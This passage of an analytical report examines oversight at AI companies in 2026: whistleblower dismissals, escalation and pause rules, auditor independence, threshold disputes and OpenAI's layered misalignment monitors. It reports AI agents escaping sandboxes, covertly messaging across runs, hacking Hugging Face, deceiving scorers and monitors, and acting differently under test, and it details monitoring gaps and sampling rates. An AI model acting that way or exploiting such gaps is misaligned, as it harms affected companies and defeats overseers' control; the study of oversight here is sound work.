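During Columbia's last flight, an engineer wrote an email arguing that the decision not to seek images of the wing was wrong and bordered on irresponsible. He never sent it, and later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

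Complaints about speaking up at OpenAI date to at least 2024, when the company dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from the company, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on advanced AI's risks. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "Right to Warn", objecting to broad confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

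The most serious dispute came around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its study of the Hugging Face intrusion. Balesni had been arguing that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. After a news site reported details of Astra's design, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher working on METR's investigation. The company fired all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies being the source of the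 leak, and the three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

In a statement on 9 October, quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. The company has not said publicly what the further breach was.

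Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put "nothing" in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Wang said the company told her it fired her over her access to an executive's inbox, which it had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

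Outsiders cannot determine why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. An AI company has legitimate secrets, and a leak investigation isn't evidence of retaliation. All three had publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development while working there. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This somewhat supports the company's claim that it tolerates dissent. But the alleged misconduct was very closely related to the researchers' safety work, and the company has published no evidence for it.

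The motive may matter less for detecting warning signs than what other employees now expect. In their letter to the board and several of OpenAI's oversight groups, the three wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Korbak said that some now feared talking to outside organisations or raising safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. But it is plausible even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three, because employees who don't know which conversations were forbidden will probably avoid some that were allowed.

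Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats also responded to the dismissals. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November.

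Later that month Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that their unreleased models had become too capable to release safely. Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside the companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some said the most advanced internal models gave misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problem could be fixed. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company.

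Axios describes a debate that was already going on within both companies, so the worries of those who went to the press had evidently reached at least some colleagues. Its account doesn't establish that they went to the press because nobody inside would listen. The sources are anonymous, so we can't tell how senior they were or whom they had tried to warn first. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that employees feared their leaders would put profits before safety. If that fear is common, staff may see little point in an internal report even when they don't expect to be punished for it.

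### Stopping by default

OpenAI's main remedy for stalled warnings is stricter escalation rules. The company says its revised incident plan is clearer about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It hasn't published the thresholds or said which officials can stop a run. Naming those officials should help in a case like the July restart, where the public still doesn't know who made the decision. It would have helped less with Challenger, because everyone on the call knew who could delay the launch and the engineers could only advise.

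The most specific rule concerns severe alerts. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring system should alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On paper, this puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue. An hour may pass between detection and a pause, nearly all of it spent alerting staff and deciding whether to pause, since OpenAI's Control Room switch can stop a model in 35 seconds.

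The evidence for the rule is limited. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, it found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI says it had improved those monitors using hindsight from the investigation. The replay also could not show whether a responder paged at night about agents hacking during a hacking test would have dismissed the alert as a false positive.

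That judgement is the weak point. On 27 June the responders correctly traced an alert to the agents, so it was not a false positive in the ordinary sense, but they still advised that the run could continue. The new rule would have required a pause only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe and had taken "false positive" to mean that nothing had happened, rather than that nothing important seemed to have happened. A deadline may make this worse, because responders will hear the next day if they wrongly pause a large training run but may never find out that they wrongly cleared an alert. Having someone else recheck a sample of cleared alerts would reduce that imbalance.

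False alarms also cost money. OpenAI estimates that the new security controls will add about 20% on average to the computing needed for some parts of training, whether or not an alert fires. Pauses add to that, though OpenAI hasn't published what one costs. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If an average pause cost $50,000, pausing would pay for itself in avoided investigation costs if at least one pause in 80 (at the lower figure) or one in 300 (at the higher one) prevented a similar incident.

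A real monitor could easily fall within that range. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate produced one real alert in 106, which would justify pausing at the higher cost but not at the lower. The case for pausing would be stronger if the harm to Hugging Face and others were counted, or if a second check cleared most false alarms before anyone had to stop a run. But if each pause cost $500,000, the rule would be hard to defend without much better monitors, and staff would be under pressure to find reasons not to apply it.

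### Channels for dissent

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. A written reply makes the substance of a warning harder to ignore and leaves evidence for later reviewers. But a reply isn't enough without the separate escalation, because it can end the matter, as it did when OpenAI's executives answered the two employees who emailed them.

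After the Columbia accident, NASA added a formal process for dissenting opinions to its rules, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss. That is almost no evidence that the process worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, 22 safe flights in a row would happen by luck about two times in three. Still, answering an objection in writing takes only a few hours of somebody's time, so little is lost if the objection turns out to be mistaken, provided that work can continue while the reply is pending.

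Anonymous channels could help people who fear retaliation. "Right to Warn" asked companies for four commitments, including an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, VentureBeat reports. Anonymity offers less protection for the most useful warnings, because a detailed report about one training run may identify its author to anyone who knows who worked on it. It also makes false alarms harder to resolve, since investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions. Employees who have heard about colleagues unlocking their phones for the security team may also doubt that any channel is anonymous.

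California's frontier AI act, SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

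That standard of proof helps in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where each side gives a different reason for the same decision. However, the law's list of protected reports does not include conversations with journalists or with outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who discusses a concern with the person best able to assess it may therefore have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general.

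There is little evidence yet on how well the law works, and experience with corporate fraud is not very encouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed about one in six of the large American frauds they studied. Most of the employees who were named said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to different duties. Employees came forward more often in health care, where they can legally claim a share of the money the government recovers. An AI researcher who reports a dangerous training run usually cannot expect such a reward, because if the warning prevents the harm, there are no damages to recover.

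## What makes an oversight group independent, and does it help?

An oversight group may fail to act on a warning if its members have something to lose by believing it. Independence is supposed to prevent this, but a company can call almost any committee independent. Outsiders can judge that claim better by asking about the group's specific arrangements.

| Part of independence | What to check | What can go wrong |
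|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who can put members on the group or take them off | Members avoid findings that could cost them their place |
| Pay | Who sets their pay, and whether they own shares | Members lose money when a release slips |
| Reporting line | Who reads their findings first | A manager softens a finding before the board sees it |
| Agenda | Who chooses what they examine | The group never looks at the weakest control |
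| Overruling | Who can set a finding aside, and whether they must give reasons | The finding is correct but changes nothing |

Few groups do well on all five. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is strong on appointment and pay, but it normally hears of a Risk Report too late to influence the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is weaker, and Stelling and colleagues point out that senior leadership can make decisions without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee is stronger under the same framework, because it can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision.

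Pay can create a conflict of interest for any employee who works on oversight. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). A safety researcher who owns shares could lose money if a warning delays a major release before the sale. Most researchers would probably still report a serious danger, but they might judge a borderline one in the company's favor.

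An oversight group's independence also depends on who chooses the cases it reviews, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI describes its advisory group's part in safety reviews loosely and doesn't specify who chooses the cases. If management does, the group could be frank about every case it receives and still miss the ones it isn't sent.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best causal evidence on independence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

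The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

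Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

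This is unusually strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or back-checks. A company that copied only one of these measures might not get the same result.

### How far the result transfers to AI

Gujarat's auditors were outside contractors who measured pollution, which had a legal limit and which a second engineer could measure again. Some AI safety findings can also be rechecked. A second person can check whether a sandbox has internet access, or rerun a capability test and compare the scores. It is harder to check whether continuing a training run is safe, because two honest and competent people could disagree.

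The experiment also dealt with auditors in Gujarat who could measure the pollution but had a reason to misreport it. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI's responders misreported what they found on 27 June, and Anthropic overlooked its January break-in because nobody had searched the right logs. Staff with more independence might have missed both.

Incentives probably mattered more when OpenAI executives answered two employees' concerns about monitoring by citing the release schedule. Of the four stages a warning must pass through, independence should help most with escalation and action, where someone may have a reason to play down what they know. It helps less when nobody has seen the precursor.

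The reduction in pollution may transfer less well to AI companies than the improvement in reporting. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could penalise plants, whereas an honest report inside an AI company has consequences only if management or the board chooses to act on it.

Back-checks are the easiest part to copy, although they work better for frequent decisions than for rare ones. Suppose a company clears 500 alerts a year, 25 of them wrongly. If someone else rechecks a random fifth, the chance that the sample includes at least one mistake is over 99%. If the company also makes ten release decisions a year and gets one wrong, a random sample of two has only a 20% chance of including the mistake. Release decisions are few and important enough that someone else should recheck them all.

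### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why a board might need information that management has not filtered. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may say what they think the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that report.

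Auditors at an AI company could examine how staff choose which dangerous capabilities to test for. They could also sit in on discussions of the results, because the people who build a model often run the tests during training and have reasons to play down a worrying score. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company is following its safety framework. A pause is expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

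He also thinks auditors could take reports from whistleblowers. An employee could tell them about a sensitive problem without taking it outside the company, and the auditors could bring it to the board. This might help staff who are afraid to talk to outside organisations, if they trust the auditors to protect their identity.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company. Executives may disagree, and some will resent having their work examined.

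Capture by management is a more damaging limit. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. A captured audit team could be worse than none, because directors who receive its reassurances may stop asking questions. Schuett recommends outside auditors to complement the internal team.

The benefits also depend on capable staff, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. A weak team might confirm that all the forms are complete without noticing that the tests they describe are meaningless.

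The research that Schuett cites links internal audit to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors, so these associations are much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Schuett knew of no frontier AI developer with an internal audit function, so there was no direct evidence from the industry.

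### How a company could build one

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical choices involved in setting up such a function. Auditors can examine a model, the technical systems around it, or the company's decision-making, and how quickly their findings go out of date depends on which they examine.

| What auditors examine | Typical questions | How quickly findings go out of date | Friction with releases |
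|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the capability tests reflect its real behaviour? Do its safeguards work? | Quickly | High |
| The surrounding systems | Do logging, access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, escalate or override a decision? | Slowly | Low |

According to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would miss most of them. Audits of systems and governance can be less frequent. For staffing, Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive who works inside the company and brings in outside specialists. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, and the outsiders are less dependent on management.

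The 2026 incidents suggest that auditors should start with the surrounding systems. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic had neglected monitoring of tests that outside companies helped run. An auditor could have found either gap by comparing a list of current evaluations with a list of monitored ones. The comparison takes patience and access to both lists, but not much knowledge of machine learning.

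Such an audit happens only if it is in the plan. Under the method Gomez and colleagues describe, the chief audit executive proposes the plan and the board approves it, which keeps management from setting the agenda. But the plan starts from the risks the company has already identified, and in early 2026 those might not have included a software package service.

### What the companies have committed to

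Published commitments fall well short of these proposals. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Seven companies (OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on it, at 50%, because its framework falls under corporate procedures that include independent internal audit, though it was unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only check procedures. Anthropic and G42 each scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10%.

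A zero at a large technology company such as Amazon or Meta probably means the company has not publicly given its auditors any responsibility for frontier AI safety, while a zero at a younger company may mean the company has no auditors.

Companies also scored poorly outside audit. Seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions about risk. On governance as a whole, the median company scored 20%. A company that copied the best commitment already made on each point would score 75%, although carrying out those commitments would be much harder than copying them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is mainly getting companies to adopt known practices, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out many of them long ago.

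The study itself has a small independence problem, because SaferAI carried it out after helping to write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

Some frameworks have changed since the versions the study scored or compared. Google DeepMind had already replaced the names of its three safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to ask who appoints the members. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came too late to be scored, but its current policy still does not provide for an audit team that reports to the board.

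European rules may push companies further. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company is managing the most serious risks adequately. The code does not require an internal audit team for this, so a company could comply with a much less independent arrangement.

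### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

A dispute in July 2026 showed what happens when a company interprets its own rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had pledged to stop developing any such model further until it had specified adequate safeguards.

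Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several specialists who thought the models involved had reached that level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework supported this. He acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute it, because the first definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents may not have demonstrated the most severe kind.

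Both readings are defensible. The agents found previously unknown flaws and attacked another company over several days without being instructed to. But they had working Hugging Face credentials, so their success does not clearly prove that they could defeat many well-defended systems. OpenAI did not tell Nolan which reading it accepted. It replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

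There had been a similar argument in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for hacking. Critics said the company had not added the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required these only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. The wording may well have supported OpenAI, but the company had written it, run the tests and chosen the less demanding interpretation.

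Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by mid-August, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, after its next model, Astra, had come close to the Critical level. A company has good reasons to revise its rules after an incident exposes their weaknesses. But if it is applying the old threshold while drafting a new one, outsiders will find it hard to tell a clarification from a convenient change.

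On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. This is some evidence against a cynical reading, because the company judged against its own immediate commercial interest, although it did so after a public incident, with many people watching. It called Astra the first model it was "designating at this level", which does not settle whether the July models should have received the same designation.

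OpenAI could make the process more independent without giving up the decision entirely. It could ask two people with no stake in the release to apply the threshold separately to the same evidence and record their reasons before management decides. If they disagreed, the threshold's definition would need work, and the board would learn this before the company relied on it. In a related arrangement with a long record in aviation, Boeing employees certified parts of their own company's aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

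### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models had crossed such thresholds. The Financial Times reported that the team had been dissolved at the end of July. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team, but the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on particular risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI told ETV Bharat that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

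The company gave efficiency as its reason. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that the change came before the planned share sale, after chief executive Sam Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Even if the explanation is sincere, management could reorganise a group whose findings might delay a product, and could do so when delay was most expensive.

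The reporting line to Jain is somewhat reassuring, since the risk leaders do not answer only to the people shipping a product. It is less clear who decides their pay, who can remove them, and whether anyone combines their separate findings. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both hacking skill and agents coordinating in ways nobody intended, so a specialist in one might have missed the other.

OpenAI had dissolved other safety teams before. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In October of that year, Miles Brundage said the company was disbanding his AGI Readiness team and distributing its staff among other teams (Fortune, 2024). It dissolved the mission alignment team in February 2026, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). Dylan Scandinaro had led Preparedness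 for only about five months before he moved to work on AI that improves itself.

A group that management can dissolve at will is weak on the first part of independence, whatever its members are like. Frequent reorganizations also make it harder for anyone to remember an odd signal from three months earlier. Moving people does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, because most of them may do the same job under another manager.

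The Next Web notes that OpenAI slowed Astra's development in early August, only days after the reported change, so somebody at the company could evidently still stop a model. But one decision made just after a serious incident is weak evidence of what will happen once the public is paying less attention.

### A critic joins the board committee

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and the Safety and Security Committee. A day later he said that rapid progress in AI could lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

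Christiano understands the technical work, which many outside directors do not, and he has shown that he will criticise the company in public. Having worked there might make him more sympathetic to its staff, but there is little sign of that in his statement.

His formal position is more limited. He attends board meetings of OpenAI's commercial arm as an observer, so he may hear about plans to speed up a release but cannot vote against them there. He is also one member of a committee that depends largely on what management sends it. An internal audit team could help by checking whether the committee's papers left out a warning like the one of 27 June.

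Christiano seems aware that a good appointment proves little. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His effect will be hard to verify unless OpenAI publishes more about what the committee reviews and when the committee disagrees with management.

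### What distance costs

People who are independent of the work usually know less about it. The Next Web presents this as the best argument for OpenAI's reorganisation. Warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers can see problems as they arise.

Events in 2026 partly support this argument. Anthropic's earliest detection depended on someone noticing odd comments in a model's code during training, and a board committee would never have read those comments. At OpenAI, the June responders knew about the agents' message board, while the more distant leaders who handled the July outage did not. Closeness did not guarantee good judgement, though, since the June responders still advised letting the run continue.

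Distance from the work can make a group worse at recognising precursors but more willing to escalate them, and these two effects can cancel out. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a team close to the work recognises 80% of precursors but escalates only 60% of those, because its members want the project to succeed. It escalates 48% of all precursors. A more distant group recognises only 50% but escalates 95% of those, which is 47.5% of all precursors. Replacing the first group with the second would barely change the total. Keeping both would raise it to about 73%, if they work separately and their misses are unrelated.

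Oversight groups that are further removed from the development team also take longer to act. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts allows about an hour between detection and a pause, which is too little time to brief a committee of outside directors. The people on call therefore need to be able to stop a run themselves. Restarting a run is less urgent, so a company could require approval from someone outside the team that wants to resume. On 6 July 2026, that person would have had perhaps a day to ask why agents in separate sandboxes had been exchanging messages.

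That person would have needed to know about the messages. If the distant group in the example saw only what the close team escalated, the two together could not do better than 48%, however independent the distant group was.

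## What must an oversight group be able to see?

By early July 2026, OpenAI's package service and evaluation transcripts contained evidence of the agents' messages, and some of its staff had come across the message board in May and June. An independent reviewer could have started from any of these sources, but would have needed permission to look and some reason to do so.

| Kind of access | What it can reveal | Example from 2026 | What it leaves out |
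|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Habits that form as a model learns | Cheating rose during the training behind the July intrusion | Faults in controls that no model has tested yet |
| Evaluation transcripts | What a model does when a task resists it | Claude Mythos 5 hesitated before publishing a malicious package | Behaviour that appears only in ordinary use |
| Models used only inside the company | How a model behaves on long, real tasks | OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox | Copies that hardly anyone uses |
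| Security logs | Activity that crosses machines or separate runs | The port sweep of 27 June | Why an agent acted as it did |
| Incident tickets | What responders knew and decided | On-call staff advised against stopping the June run | Anything nobody reported |
| Staff | Doubts and oddities that nobody wrote down | A team saw the message board in May | What people have not noticed or are afraid to say |

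A reviewer often needs two of these at once. On 19 July, agents running on a second internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service using material the earlier agents had left there. The second run's transcripts could show the agents finding this material, but a reviewer would need records from other runs to explain how it got there.

Tickets have a similar problem. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion notes that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Staff treated the July outage as a security incident, so a safety researcher who read only reports of model misbehaviour might have missed it.

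An oversight group also needs a list of the models that are running. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the intrusion. It then found another, little-used version and shut that down on 29 July. If a company needs six more days to find and shut down a model during an emergency, its oversight group probably can't rely on an ordinary inventory.

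### What a release review misses

Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that did most of the hacking, and the company never intended to release it. A committee that met only before releases would therefore have had no occasion to discuss it. Even when a company plans a release, the meeting comes after training and often after months of internal use, too late to prevent any incident during that time.

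The version under review may also behave much better than the one staff have been running. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Suppose a model compromises infrastructure in 50% of runs without this production setup and 0.5% of runs with it. A reviewer who saw 100 runs with the production setup would have about a 61% chance of finding no cases, even though staff running the model without it would have a serious problem.

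*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar concern from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that, judging by the year's incidents, the evaluations companies publish before releasing a model may not represent how they have used it.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and treats fixed tests as only one of three approaches. The others are monitoring during training and deployment, and auditing that tries to expose misbehaviour. A committee can use the results of all three, but monitoring helps with prevention only if someone reads the results while the model is still running.

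### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations where the intrusion began. It had focused its monitoring more on employees' use of coding agents than on research workloads. It isn't clear how much of OpenAI's training the monitors covered before July.

OpenAI had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards for these evaluations. This makes sense for safeguards that block hacking, because they make it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the transcript, because it doesn't affect the score. One plausible explanation for the gap in monitoring is that staff expected the sandbox to contain whatever the agents did.

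OpenAI could probably have avoided the gap with tools it already had. Its coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI tried this on some transcripts from the intrusion and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. These results suggest that the evidence was easy enough to read. But the experiments were preliminary and used transcripts that OpenAI already knew were bad, so they provide little evidence about false alarms.

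Gioino notes that Anthropic's break-ins also happened without the monitoring it uses on public versions of its models. This makes it less likely that the lack of monitoring was one team's mistake.

### The system OpenAI described in October

On 29 October, OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a description of its expanded monitoring. The system has four layers. The cheap checks come first, and the more expensive ones look only at what is left. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes them:

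- **Layer 0:** Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms.
- **Layer 1:** Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- **Layer 2:** An investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier work and run code to check the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security problems that may need a quick response and another for behaviour that deserves research.
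- **Layer 3:** For sensitive work, an investigator compares the transcript with network logs, system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

The most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip Layer 0 and go straight to the model-based reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checking them at least every 30 minutes, which should reduce how long extended work goes unchecked.

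Layer 0 also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. A single bad session that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being sampled, but if the same misbehaviour recurs in 45 such sessions, the chance of sampling at least one is about 90%.

The sample could also help OpenAI estimate what the probes miss. Suppose the probes flag 240 real cases in a month and the 5% sample contains three more. This would suggest about 60 real cases in the unflagged activity, so the probes' recall would be about 80%. With only three cases, the estimate would be rough, and it would leave out anything the later layers failed to recognise, but it would be more informative than a list of successful catches.

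OpenAI monitors all training and evaluations only for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For less capable models that still surpass GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads, according to The Tribune. The research model behind the July intrusion was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came before Astra, so OpenAI might not monitor every workload for a similar model today. Unless OpenAI says which workloads it leaves out, no one can tell whether an evaluation like the one in July would be monitored.

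Monitoring can also cover less than intended. Outside testers found that, between May and July, an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system may not have reviewed about 10% of the internal Codex traffic it was meant to cover (Diario TI, *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, 2026, in Spanish).

OpenAI uses a different version of the monitoring system when customers use its most capable models, partly for privacy reasons. This version can pause a conversation and notify the customer, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. An oversight group that relied on internal alerts would therefore learn less about how these models behave after release.

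OpenAI estimated in August that its safety monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This gives managers a reason to leave some workloads unmonitored, and an oversight group should be able to see which ones.

### The replay

OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders could have interrupted the agents "well before our models were able to access external services".

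The timing is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own chronology. Agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face. If "more than 30 hours" means 30-odd hours, the alert would have come on 9 or 10 July. By then, agents had been online for more than a day and had taken over a customer's application on Modal. OpenAI may be counting from a later event, such as 9 July, when agents took control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. An alert at that point could still have protected Hugging Face, but it would have come too late to prevent all access to outside services.

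The replay is also an easy test in two respects. OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, and the July agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's technical report describes them as highly explicit even about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. A monitor that reads reasoning should do well on transcripts like these, but might do worse on a model that writes less.

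A monitor that alerted staff to every evaluation would also have passed the replay. Readers would need the false-alarm rate on ordinary activity to rule out such indiscriminate alerting, and press accounts of the October post give none. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not publish detection rates either. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI, in an earlier account of its monitor for coding agents, acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed problems in real traffic. OpenAI now runs simulated attacks and audits of current traffic, which could eventually provide that figure.

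There is indirect evidence that false alarms are common. OpenAI sends alerts around the clock only for its most advanced training, because doing so for all workloads would produce too many false ones. It sends alerts from other work during working hours, and has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. A person may therefore not hear promptly about a problem in Codex traffic, even if "all" of it is monitored.

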